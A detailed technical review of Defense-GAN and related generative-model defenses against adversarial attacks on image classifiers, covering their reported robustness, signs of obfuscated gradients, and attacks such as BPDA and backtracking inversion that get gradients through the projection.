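Their 84.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is nearly twice what Defense-GAN achieved, but the result doesn't apply to a defense, because the search started from the average code of the class predicted for the image. For an adversarial image, that prediction would often be wrong, and the search would start in the attacker's chosen class. The generator also took a class label as an additional input. Even with this help, projection lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points. Retraining the classifier on reconstructions did not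 restore accuracy to its level on the original images, so labeling error can't fully explain the drop, and some reconstructions probably no longer showed the original class at all.

Range error is severe on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Pan, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation*, tried to reconstruct a thousand ImageNet photographs with BigGAN, a large generator trained on that dataset. Searching over latent codes alone left a mean squared error of 0.030, so a typical pixel was off by about 17% of the brightness range. When they also adjusted the generator's weights for each photograph, the error fell to 0.0013, or about 4% of the range. The size of the improvement suggests that most of these photographs were outside BigGAN's range, though adjusting the weights may also make the search easier. Pan and colleagues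 attribute the gap to limited capacity and to mode collapse, in which a GAN stops producing some kinds of training images.

Defense-GAN lowered the classifier's accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs from 1.4% to 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing, because the projection destroyed more of the images' content than it restored.

### The untrained-network variant

The ImageNet version of INC uses the Deep Image Prior, which fits an untrained network to each image. Its range error is close to zero, so the defense depends entirely on stopping the fitting early, which amounts to introducing search error on purpose.

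Ilyas and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs with the classifier ResNet152. They attacked only the classifier, using the Basic Iterative Method, a repeated form of FGSM. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1.

| Largest change per pixel | Maximum steps | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 71% | 52% | 5% | 49% |
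| 0.05 | 500 | 71% | 52% | 2% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 71% | 35% | 1% | 30% |

The clean accuracy of the defended classifier changes from row to row because the defenders chose the number of steps to suit the attack. In use, they would have to choose it before knowing the attack. Setting it for the strongest of these attacks loses half of the correct answers on clean photographs, while setting it for a weaker one leaves the stronger perturbation in the reconstruction. Choosing L involves the same trade-off, but with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

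*Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (2021) tracked a classifier's output as the network fitted an adversarial photograph. In its example, the reconstruction's predicted class changed several times and ended at the class predicted for the adversarial image. The best number of steps may differ between photographs, so a fixed number may not suit all of them.

### Reconstruction quality in 2025 and 2026

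Better inversion methods have mostly reduced range error by giving the search more numbers to adjust. *MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) reports that StyleGAN reconstructions often lose fine detail even with a separate code for each layer of the generator, and that accurate ones also require setting some of the generator's internal feature maps. A survey, *Image Inversion* (2025), also covers methods that adjust the generator's weights for each image, which takes more computing time. This extra freedom is useful for photo editing, but in a defense it also lets reconstructions reproduce a wider range of perturbations.

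Plain Defense-GAN still seems to fail on CIFAR-10. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) reports that a classifier with 89.6% accuracy on clean images scored only 8.5% to 9.6% with this defense under FGSM, PGD and CW attacks, about what guessing would give. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions corresponds to a typical pixel error of only about 3% of the brightness range, so they may have kept the perturbation. Because the images had been attacked, these results don't show how much accuracy is lost to projection alone.

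Modern autoencoders preserve classes much better. In *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025), accuracy at classifying microscope images into nine tissue types fell only from 96.3% to 94.4% after compression and reconstruction, or to 95.7% when the autoencoder had additional training. In *ChannelTok* (2026), accuracy on reconstructed ImageNet photographs rose steadily with the number of tokens (units of compressed data) the model could use per image. Neither experiment searched a GAN's latent codes or included an attack, and a reconstruction that keeps this much detail could also keep much of an adversarial perturbation.

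## What robustness did the original paper report, and what warning signs did its tests contain?

Samangouei and colleagues gave their white-box attacker the classifier, the generator and the random starting codes, and the classifier defended by Defense-GAN still labeled 92% to 99% of the attacked MNIST digits correctly. An attacker who knew none of this did more damage. A better-informed attacker can always copy a less-informed one, so this result suggests that the white-box attacks failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defense.

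### Black-box results

The tests used three convolutional classifiers (A, B and C) and one with only fully connected layers (D). Samangouei and colleagues set L = 200 and R = 10 and compared Defense-GAN with the autoencoder defense MagNet and with adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. They generated those examples with FGSM.

The black-box attacker started with 150 images, created synthetic variations, queried the target for their labels, and trained a substitute network on this small dataset. The attacker then ran FGSM with ε = 0.3 on the substitute and submitted the resulting images to the target. The table shows accuracy when the substitute was network E, which is network D without its dropout layers. Defense-GAN's classifiers were trained on reconstructions, and adversarial training used the same ε as the attack.

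| Images | Classifier | No defense | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 0.543 | 0.914 | 0.671 | 0.967 |
| MNIST | B | 0.213 | 0.884 | 0.463 | 0.112 |
| MNIST | C | 0.805 | 0.922 | 0.676 | 0.984 |
| MNIST | D | 0.393 | 0.916 | 0.607 | 0.768 |
| Fashion-MNIST | A | 0.365 | 0.479 | 0.331 | 0.695 |
| Fashion-MNIST | B | 0.312 | 0.372 | 0.312 | 0.262 |
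| Fashion-MNIST | C | 0.207 | 0.487 | 0.302 | 0.750 |
| Fashion-MNIST | D | 0.254 | 0.401 | 0.340 | 0.509 |

On MNIST, Defense-GAN was more consistent than adversarial training. Its accuracy stayed near 0.9 for every classifier it protected, while adversarial training was excellent for A and C but worse than no defense for B. Adversarial training also depended on anticipating the attack correctly. When Samangouei and colleagues trained A with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3 using another substitute model, its accuracy was 0.622, compared with 0.965 when the two ε values matched.

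Defense-GAN was much less effective on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial training with the matching ε outperformed it for three of the four classifiers. Samangouei and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbation, since even people find clothing images with ε = 0.3 hard to recognize. Their results with smaller perturbations support this explanation. For classifier F at L = 400, accuracy was 0.884 with ε = 0.1, 0.749 with ε = 0.2 and 0.513 with ε = 0.3.

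These black-box results seem sound for the attacks tested. *Invert and Defend* repeated the procedure with a different generator and found accuracies of 0.940 on MNIST and 0.632 on Fashion-MNIST, both slightly higher than most of the original figures. But FGSM takes only one step, and these attacks did not account for the projection.

### White-box results

Samangouei and colleagues used three white-box attacks. Besides FGSM, they ran RAND+FGSM, which first moves every pixel up or down at random by α = 0.05 and then takes an FGSM step of 0.25 from there. The random move helps against classifiers whose gradients are misleading right at the original image. The third attack was CW with the ℓ2 norm, which ran for 100 steps and had no limit on the size of the perturbation. These are the MNIST results for FGSM and CW:

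| Attack | Classifier | No defense | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A | 0.217 | 0.988 | 0.191 | 0.651 |
| FGSM | B | 0.022 | 0.956 | 0.082 | 0.060 |
| FGSM | C | 0.331 | 0.989 | 0.163 | 0.786 |
| FGSM | D | 0.038 | 0.980 | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| CW | A | 0.141 | 0.989 | 0.038 | 0.077 |
| CW | B | 0.032 | 0.916 | 0.034 | 0.280 |
| CW | C | 0.126 | 0.989 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
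| CW | D | 0.032 | 0.983 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

Defense-GAN's accuracy under RAND+FGSM differed from its accuracy under plain FGSM by at most 0.012. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracies under FGSM were 0.879, 0.629, 0.896 and 0.875 for the four classifiers. The second classifier, B, had an accuracy of only 0.747 without any attack or defense.

The original paper also reports tests of gender classification on CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels, using two restarts instead of ten. Undefended accuracy was about 0.95 on clean faces and below 0.1 under FGSM. With Defense-GAN, accuracy was between 0.914 and 0.926 under FGSM, but only between 0.747 and 0.821 under CW. MagNet's accuracy was about 0.1 under all three attacks. That is far worse than guessing between two answers, so the attacks were reversing most of MagNet's answers.

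On these figures, Defense-GAN did far better than both alternatives. But adversarial training was a weak baseline here, because it used one-step FGSM examples, and training on those gives little protection against stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues had already proposed training on PGD examples instead. Athalye and colleagues later tested that version on CIFAR-10 and could not reduce its accuracy below the level Mądry and colleagues had reported.

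### Detection by reconstruction error

Samangouei and colleagues also used the reconstruction error to detect attacks. Like INC's rejection test, their detector flags an input when the squared distance ‖G(z*) − x‖² reaches a threshold θ. Lowering θ catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images flagged at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

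The Defense-GAN paper plotted ROC curves for using reconstruction error to detect black-box FGSM attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Detection worked well when the search used many gradient descent steps and restarts, and the number of restarts mattered most. A poor search leaves a large reconstruction error on clean images too, which makes them look like attacks. When the perturbation size ε was very small, the test could not catch most attacks without also flagging many clean images.

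A rough calculation explains the dependence on ε. If the projection removes most of the perturbation, the reconstruction error rises by the perturbation's mean square. That is up to 0.09 per pixel at ε = 0.3, many times the 0.005 that Bora and colleagues measured on clean digits, but at most 0.01 at ε = 0.1. A typical CW perturbation only about doubles the error, and a clean digit that the generator reproduces badly could easily have an error that large.

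*Invert and Defend* measured the area under the curve for Defense-GAN against more attacks. Its results aren't a direct repeat of the original test, because the paper's test script, Inv-GAN's *whitebox.py* (2019), compares classifier features instead of pixels by default.

| Images | FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.956 | 0.775 |
| CelebA | 0.875 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.682 |

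*Invert and Defend* argues that detection and projection complement each other, because large perturbations that spoil the classification are easy to detect, and small ones that escape detection are easy to remove. This argument holds for attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who knew about the threshold would try to keep the reconstruction error low, but none of the attacks in the table were designed to do this.

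### The unrolling argument

Samangouei and colleagues attributed the high white-box accuracies to the difficulty of computing gradients through the whole defense. The generator and the classifier are ordinary networks, so computing gradients through them is easy. But the code z* comes out of L steps of gradient descent, and an attacker who wants the gradient with respect to the input x has to "unroll" the descent, treating all L steps as one long computation and applying the chain rule through each. They considered this increasingly prohibitive as L grows.

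The recursion is short enough to write down for a single start. Let M_t be the matrix of how much each number in the code z_t changes when each pixel of x changes. The starting code doesn't depend on x, so M_0 = 0. Differentiating the descent step gives

M_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) M_t + 2η J(z_t)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, J is the generator's Jacobian and H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of ‖G(z) − x‖² with respect to z. The last term is the direct effect of x on the current step. The other term carries forward its effect on all earlier steps, multiplied by another factor of I − ηH_t each time.

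With L = 200, the effect of x on the first step passes through 199 such factors. It falls to less than a billionth of its size if each factor shrinks it by 10%, and grows about 170 million times if each enlarges it by 10%. Enlargement happens wherever the distance surface curves downward, as it must somewhere between two valleys. A gradient that mixes such sizes may be useless for deciding which way to change the image.

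The gradient becomes unreliable because a real generator is curved, not simply because the search is long. In the linear example, the derivative of the reconstruction along each image direction is exactly the fraction that the search recovers, 1 − (1 − 2ηs²)^L, which approaches 1 as L increases. When L is large, the early steps have almost no effect, but the later ones make up for it, so an attacker gets an accurate gradient however long the search runs. Restarts add to the problem that curvature causes, because a tiny change in x can switch which of the ten reconstructions is closest, and the output then jumps in a way that the gradient can't predict.

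The computation that unrolling requires is a weaker argument. Automatic differentiation works backward through the steps without building the full matrices M_t, and takes only a few times as long as the search. At 0.68 seconds per search, an attack of 100 steps would take minutes per image. Athalye and colleagues also object to counting the attacker's computing time as robustness, because an adversarial example still exists if it takes ten seconds to find instead of one. Chen, Xie and Zhu later obtained a gradient by tracing the search back along its path, and their attack broke Defense-GAN more effectively than earlier ones.

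Samangouei and colleagues support this argument with the effect of L on classifier A. Under white-box FGSM on MNIST, A's accuracy rose from 0.947 at L = 25 to 0.988 at L = 200, and they conclude that a larger L makes the defense significantly more robust to gradient-based attacks. But a small L also lowers accuracy on clean images. Classifier F's clean accuracy rose by 5.9 points between the same two settings, from 0.927 to 0.986, while A's accuracy under attack rose by 4.1 points. They don't report A's clean accuracy at L = 25, so the two gains can't be compared on the same classifier. Still, better reconstructions could account for all of A's improvement, even if the defense became no harder to attack.

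### Obfuscated gradients

Even if the unrolling argument is right, it only shows that one way of finding adversarial examples is difficult. Researchers already had a name for defenses that deprive attackers of useful gradients: gradient masking. They also knew that it gives incomplete protection. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for the cases where masking follows necessarily from the way someone designed the defense. They distinguish three types:

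- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defense rounds pixel values, an operation with no useful derivative.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, usually because the defense repeats a computation many times.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" groups Defense-GAN with defenses that rely on vanishing or exploding gradients. PixelDefend is in the same group, and its inventors, like Defense-GAN's, dismissed attacks through the defense as requiring too much computation and prone to vanishing gradients. Defense-GAN is also partly random because its projection starts from random codes. Samangouei and colleagues gave their white-box attacker these codes but noticed that withholding them made little difference. This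 could mean that randomness contributed little to the defense, but an attack that got no useful information through the projection would have produced the same result.

### Five symptoms

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of obfuscated gradients, which anyone can check against published results. The table applies them to the Defense-GAN paper.

| Symptom | Defense-GAN's results |
|---|---|
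| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | Present for every classifier on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST |
| Attacks with no distortion limit don't always succeed | Present for every classifier on MNIST and CelebA |
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | Mixed |
| A larger distortion limit doesn't help the attacker | Absent in black-box tests, no white-box tests |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No tests |

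The most telling warning sign is that black-box FGSM lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy more than white-box FGSM did with the same ε. For classifier A on MNIST, accuracy was 0.931 and 0.914 under the black-box attacks, which used two different substitutes, and 0.988 under the white-box attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the black-box figures were 0.586 and 0.479, and the white-box figure was 0.879. The same pattern held for classifiers B, C and D with both substitutes. Without a defense, and with MagNet, the white-box attack always did more damage, as expected. On MNIST, for example, the undefended A scored 0.634 and 0.543 under the black-box attacks and 0.217 under the white-box one. A generally weak white-box attack therefore can't explain the reversal with Defense-GAN. Adversarial training also showed the reversal, but only on Fashion-MNIST, for A, C and D, and by smaller margins.

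Since a white-box attacker could have trained the same substitute, A's real white-box accuracy was at most about 0.914 on MNIST and 0.479 on Fashion-MNIST. Readers could have worked out these limits from the paper's own tables. The later attack by Ilyas and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. In their review of earlier defenses, Samangouei and colleagues write that adversarial training tends to do better against white-box attacks than black-box ones, and they attribute this to gradient masking, but they don't discuss the same pattern in their own results.

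The CW results are almost as revealing. CW doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a picture of a 7, which a good classifier would call a 7. The attack should therefore succeed close to 100% of the time against any classifier, with or without a defense. With Defense-GAN, CW caused errors on at most 8.4% of digits, and on about 1% for classifiers A and C. Such low error rates mean that the attack's search for a perturbation failed.

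The CW attack was also badly tuned. It left the undefended classifier A correct on 14% of digits and C on 13%, when both should have been near zero. Samangouei and colleagues fixed the constant c at 100 and used a learning rate of 10, which is probably far too large for pixel values between 0 and 1. In *Invert and Defend*, CW reduced an undefended MNIST classifier's accuracy to 1% with the same number of iterations, and the accompanying script uses a learning rate of 0.2 and searches for a good c. Poor tuning doesn't explain everything, since the original settings brought MagNet's accuracy below 4%.

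The comparison between one-step and iterative attacks is harder to interpret. FGSM and CW gave nearly the same results on MNIST for classifiers A, C and D, but CW was more effective against B and against all four face classifiers. The attacks also produce perturbations of different sizes. FGSM moves every pixel of a digit by 0.3, which gives a perturbation of length 8.4, while CW searches for the shortest perturbation that works, and projection can remove shorter perturbations more easily.

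Passing all five checks would not have shown that Defense-GAN was robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defense that passes them all by adding random noise inside a network. On a hundred ImageNet classes, this defense raised accuracy under PGD from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack's gradient was averaged over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than without the defense. Failed checks are still useful warnings, and Defense-GAN's tables contained two clear ones.

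### Did the white-box attacks go through the projection?

Published accounts give conflicting descriptions of the white-box attacks on Defense-GAN. The attacks may have unrolled the gradient descent and computed gradients through the whole defense, or they may have computed gradients for the classifier alone and projected the finished adversarial images afterward. In the second case, the attacks did not account for the defense.

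Samangouei and colleagues suggest, but do not state, that their white-box attack unrolled the projection's gradient descent. They define a white-box attacker as one who can compute gradients on both the classifier and the defense networks, and they give the attacker the random starting codes, which are useful only for an attack through the projection. But they also call the necessary computation prohibitive. Athalye and colleagues state that the attack unrolled the descent, and they infer from its poor results that unrolling breaks the gradients.

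*Invert and Defend*, which shares two authors with the Defense-GAN paper, gives a different impression, describing end-to-end attacks in the Defense-GAN and PixelDefend papers as "either not considered or not successful". The phrase covers both papers, so it's unclear which description applies to which. But *Invert and Defend* then attacks the classifier alone and presents this as following the earlier work. Inv-GAN's script also builds its FGSM and CW attacks on the classifier alone and applies the projection only to the finished images, but it dates from 2019, so it can't show how the 2018 tests worked. The instructions for the original code by Samangouei and colleagues name the script that produced the white-box tables, but don't explain how it computed gradients.

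The reported accuracies suggest, though not conclusively, that the original attack unrolled the projection. When *Invert and Defend* ran FGSM on the classifier alone, Defense-GAN's accuracy was 0.83 on MNIST and 0.34 on Fashion-MNIST. The original paper reports much higher accuracies for classifier A, 0.988 and 0.879. If the original attack had also targeted the classifier alone, it should have done at least as much damage as FGSM on a substitute, but it did less. A broken gradient would explain this, because it produces a perturbation close to random noise, which projection removes well. However, the two papers used different generators and classifiers, so part of the gap may have another cause.

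The tests could not show how Defense-GAN would hold up against an attacker who had a usable gradient, whether or not the attacks went through the projection. If they did, they followed gradients that didn't lead to adversarial examples. Otherwise, they targeted the undefended classifier, and the defense was applied to the resulting images afterward.

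## How did attackers get a usable gradient through the projection?

Attackers who could not differentiate Defense-GAN's search computed gradients by replacing it with a function that was easier to differentiate. Trained encoders mostly failed as replacements, but the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, produced an attack that cut the defense's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. A later attack differentiated only a few steps near the end of the search and needed perturbations 22% to 50% shorter than the identity-function attack did.

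Let P(x) be the reconstruction that the projection returns for an input x. Let f be the attacker's loss, which depends on the classifier alone and is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. The attacker changes x to lower f(P(x)), and by the chain rule the gradient is

∇ₓ f(P(x)) = D(x)ᵀ ∇f(P(x))

D(x), the Jacobian of the projection, is the hard factor to get. Each of its entries is how much one pixel of the reconstruction changes when one pixel of the input changes. The attacker can easily get the other factor, ∇f(P(x)), by running the defense and differentiating the classifier at the reconstruction.

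### An encoder in place of the search

An encoder E estimates an image's latent code in a single pass, so G(E(x)) is differentiable. In the first version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues used this approach to attack INC after unrolling its search had failed. They took the encoder and generator of a variational autoencoder, which are trained together, and ran FGSM through the encoder, generator and classifier. The resulting images typically did not fool INC.

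In their examples, which changed each pixel by up to 0.1, the encoder gave the attacked digits codes that generated images of another class. Gradient descent on the same digits found codes whose images were closer to the input and still showed the right class. The attack had found adversarial examples for the encoder, which is itself a neural network. Misleading the encoder did not affect INC, which compares generated images with the input directly.

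A single FGSM step is a weak test, but a later attack through an encoder did little better. *Invert and Defend* trained its encoder only on generated images, to recover each image's latent code and produce a realistic reconstruction close to the original. The attack followed the gradient of the classifier's loss through this encoder and the generator. The paper calls this a reparameterization attack, but Athalye and colleagues use that term for a search over latent codes. The table gives the accuracies, with FGSM on the classifier alone for comparison.

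| Images | Defense-GAN, clean | Defense-GAN, encoder attack | Defense-GAN, FGSM on classifier | No defense, encoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| CelebA | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the encoder attack had no effect on Defense-GAN. On the other two datasets, it did less damage than FGSM, which did not take the defense into account. The paper gives a size limit for FGSM but none for the encoder attack, so the perturbations may have differed in size. Still, an attack designed for a defense should do at least as much damage as one that does not account for it, so the 0.92 accuracy on MNIST is not evidence of robustness.

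The same problem turned up with diffusion purifiers, a newer kind of defense. They add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, which generates images in many small denoising steps. The attack in *Keep It Real* (2025) ran the real purifier but took gradients from a stand-in for it, an image-to-image network called a U-Net. On 100 images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, accuracy was 69%, higher than without the attack. Even changes of up to 64/255 did only about as much harm as random noise. A stand-in can therefore produce images similar to the real defense's and still have useless gradients.

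### BPDA: treating the projection as the identity

Athalye and colleagues needed no trained stand-in. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defense forward and uses a differentiable substitute only for computing gradients. For a defense that returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function. If P(x) ≈ x, they reasoned, then D(x) is roughly the identity matrix, and

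∇ₓ f(P(x)) ≈ ∇f(P(x))

Against Defense-GAN, with a penalty on the length of the perturbation, the attack is a short loop:

1. Start with x′ = x, the clean image.
2. Run the full projection on x′ to get the reconstruction P(x′).
3. Compute ∇f at P(x′), with one backward pass through the classifier.
4. Use it as if it were the gradient at x′, and update x′ ← x′ − α[2(x′ − x) + c∇f(P(x′))].
5. Clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and return to step 2.

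Here α is the step size, and c sets the weight given to getting a wrong label relative to keeping the perturbation small. The gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. But each step uses the image the classifier actually receives, so the attacker can't mistake fooling the substitute for fooling the defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass too, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

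Two functions with similar outputs can have different derivatives. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, but over larger moves the output follows the input. The average slope is therefore 1, which makes the identity function an excellent substitute for computing gradients. A projection also follows the input when the input moves along the generator's range. But when the input moves away from the range at a right angle, the reconstruction hardly changes, so the slope in that direction stays near 0 even when averaged over larger moves.

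BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The successful attacks had a maximum normalized distortion of 0.0051, which is an ℓ2 length of about 4. Athalye and colleagues give the success rate as 45% in their main text, which matches the 55% accuracy, and as 50% in the appendix on Defense-GAN, which is probably a loose rounding.

The 55% was also measured on a particular version of the defense. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Athalye's team ran the projection with 20,000 steps and 20 restarts, while the original paper used 200 steps and ten restarts, so each projection took 200 times as many gradient computations. A longer search gives steadier reconstructions, which helps an attacker, and also retains more of the perturbation. BPDA might therefore have done worse against the original settings, but we can't tell by how much from the 55% alone.

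The same technique reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Athalye and colleagues fully circumvented all seven defenses with obfuscated gradients except Defense-GAN, which they circumvented only in part. In slides for an ICML talk, Carlini (2018) listed Defense-GAN as a challenge for other researchers, along with adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

*Invert and Defend* reports different results for BPDA, which left Defense-GAN with an accuracy of 0.79 on MNIST and 0.59 on Fashion-MNIST. The paper gives no accuracy for CIFAR-10 and CelebA because the attack added such intense noise. Against the paper's own encoder-assisted defense, BPDA had to erase parts of a digit's strokes, whereas attacks on the classifier alone mostly changed the background around the digit.

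*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports that Defense-GAN's accuracy fell by 45% on MNIST, citing Athalye and colleagues, and by 59% on Fashion-MNIST. If the Fashion-MNIST figure is in percentage points, BPDA reduced accuracy far more there than in *Invert and Defend*, where accuracy was still 59% after the attack. Without matching perturbation sizes, these results can't establish how well BPDA works on Fashion-MNIST.

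BPDA with the identity is still used. *PurSAMERE* (2026) applies it to a purifier that runs an iterative optimization, with 20 and 200 attack steps to make up for the approximate gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that, on clean images, blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. BPDA is effective against blurring and JPEG compression but much less effective against diffusion purifiers.

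### What the identity loses: a linear generator

A linear generator shows exactly where BPDA goes wrong. Let G(z) = Wz again, where W has n rows and k orthonormal columns, so that P(x) = WWᵀx. The Jacobian of this projection is WWᵀ at every x, and the two gradients are

true gradient: WWᵀ∇f
BPDA gradient: ∇f = WWᵀ∇f + (I − WWᵀ)∇f

The BPDA gradient is the true gradient plus a component perpendicular to the generator's range. The projection removes that component before classification, so a BPDA step changes the reconstruction exactly as much as a step along the true gradient would. It also moves the input further from the clean image, which adds distortion without affecting the label.

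How much of the BPDA perturbation is wasted depends on how the gradient divides between the part along the generator's range and the part perpendicular to it. If the two parts have equal length, the perturbation is about 1.4 times as long as necessary, so one of length 4 has the effect of one of length 2.8. If the gradient points in a random direction, a share k/n of its squared length lies along the range, where k is the length of the code and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, the perturbation is then about 2.5 times as long as necessary for a 128-number code and 6.3 times for a 20-number one. The real waste should be smaller, because a classifier's gradient isn't random and much of it may follow the strokes that distinguish digits.

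The distance penalty in step 4 does not remove the useless part of the gradient. When the two terms of the update balance, the perturbation is −(c/2)∇f, which includes both parts in their original proportions.

In this example, the Jacobian of P is WWᵀ, not the identity, even when x′ is exactly in the generator's range and P(x′) = x′. The problem therefore doesn't depend only on how far x′ is from the range, since two functions can have the same value at a point but different derivatives there.

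The reconstruction error is a special case. BPDA with the identity is useless for it, because if P(x) counts as x, then P(x) − x never changes and its gradient is zero. The 2022 conditional-inversion paper makes this point about its own defense, which relies on how closely a generator can reproduce the input. But the exact gradient of the squared error needs no Jacobian at all:

∇ₓ ‖P(x) − x‖² = 2(x − P(x))

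This holds because z* already minimizes the distance, so a small change in z* has no first-order effect on that distance. An attacker who has to stay under INC's rejection threshold can use this formula to pull x′ toward its reconstruction. Changing the label remains the hard part, because the search does not minimize f.

### Differentiating the solution instead of the search

For a real generator, the attacker can compute D(x) without going through the search, by using what is true at its end. At a minimum z*, the gradient of ‖G(z) − x‖² with respect to z is zero. If x changes slightly, z* must move so that this gradient stays at zero. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, write the resulting formula, known as implicit differentiation, as

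∂z*/∂x = −H⁻¹g

H is the k × k matrix of second derivatives of the distance with respect to the code, and g is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, once with respect to the code and once with respect to the pixels. For squared distance, g = −2J(z*)ᵀ, where J is the generator's Jacobian. The Jacobian of the whole projection is then

D(x) = 2 J(z*) H⁻¹ J(z*)ᵀ

For the linear generator, J = W and H = 2I, so the formula gives WWᵀ, as it should. The formula doesn't depend on the path the search took, so the gradient can't vanish or explode over hundreds of search steps.

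Chen, Xie and Zhu decided against this method because the attacker has to invert H at every update of the image, which takes a lot of computation when the code is long and the attack needs many updates. This objection is weak for the generators in their own tests. With a code of 32 numbers, H is a 32 × 32 matrix, and building it takes about 32 extra derivative computations, fewer than the hundreds of steps the search needs anyway. The objection would be stronger for codes with thousands of numbers.

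A better reason for caution is that the formula assumes an exact minimum. In the earlier linear example, a 200-step search recovered only 33% of the input along a direction with s² = 0.01. Implicit differentiation would give 100%, because it describes the ideal projection, which responds more strongly in weak directions than the search the defense actually runs. If changing the code in some direction barely affects the distance, H is also nearly singular, so inverting it magnifies small numerical errors.

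### The inversion attack: five steps from the end

Chen, Xie and Zhu approximated the derivative by unrolling a very short search. Unrolling the complete one was impractical in their view even at 50 steps. But the number of steps depends on where the search starts, and an attacker who has already found z* can choose a start right next to it. Each update of the image works like this:

1. Run the ordinary search on the current image x′ to find z*.
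2. Take five steps of gradient *ascent* from z*, which lead to a nearby code with a slightly worse match.
3. Take five steps of gradient descent from there, back to z*.
4. Differentiate through those five descent steps only, and use the result to update x′.

The five descent steps back to z* end at nearly the same code as the full search, and their result depends on x′ in nearly the same way. Their step size η′ is the largest value at which the descent still returns to z*, found in a short trial run. The objective has the same form as in the CW attack.

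To see what five steps capture, take the recursion for unrolled descent from the previous section and treat J and H as constant near z*. After T′ steps, the derivative of the code is

(I + A + A² + … + A^(T′−1)) · 2η′Jᵀ, with A = I − η′H

With infinitely many steps, the sum in brackets becomes (η′H)⁻¹, and the result is 2H⁻¹Jᵀ, the formula from implicit differentiation. So backtracking keeps the first few terms of a series that sums to the exact answer.

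Theorem 1 in the paper applies when the search has found the optimal z*, the step size satisfies η′‖H‖ ≤ 1, and the new starting code isn't far from z*. Under these conditions, the attack's derivative approximately equals the exact series cut off at T′, and the matrix A has norm at most 1. The terms of the series therefore don't grow, but the omitted ones may not be small, because A's norm can be exactly 1, and then the terms may hardly shrink.

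The linear generator gives an idea of how much of the gradient is lost. If η′ is as large as the theorem permits, the five steps recover the whole gradient along the direction with the largest s², 41% of it along a direction where s² is a tenth as large, and only 5% where s² is a hundredth as large. This is why a large η′ is worth trying. The attack therefore makes too little use of directions with small s². But unlike BPDA's gradient, this one lies entirely along the range, so the attacker adds no distortion that the projection will remove.

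Chen, Xie and Zhu also trained an encoder on images generated from random mixtures of two latent codes. Starting the search in step 1 from the encoder's estimate halves the number of search steps, and the search corrects any errors in that estimate. They decided against using the estimate in place of z* because it is usually further from the true solution than z* is, and the inaccurate gradient could make the attack fail. This is consistent with what Ilyas and colleagues had seen.

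### How much better than BPDA?

The tests used 100 images and two-class tasks, which were telling 3s from 5s on MNIST and planes from horses on CIFAR-10. The images had 32 × 32 pixels with values from −1 to 1, so every distance is twice what it would be on a scale from 0 to 1. All attacks made 75 updates and used the same kind of objective. On both datasets, the inversion attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy more than BPDA did at the same distortion. The table shows the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations on MNIST for generators with different code lengths.

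| Numbers in the latent code | Inversion attack | BPDA | BPDA ÷ inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 | 1.3 |

Shortening the code from 32 numbers to 8 means that an attacker using the inversion attack needs perturbations only 3% longer. With BPDA, the increase is 63%, almost all of which comes from the weakness of BPDA. A researcher who tested only with BPDA would therefore wrongly conclude that the shorter code makes the defense much more robust.

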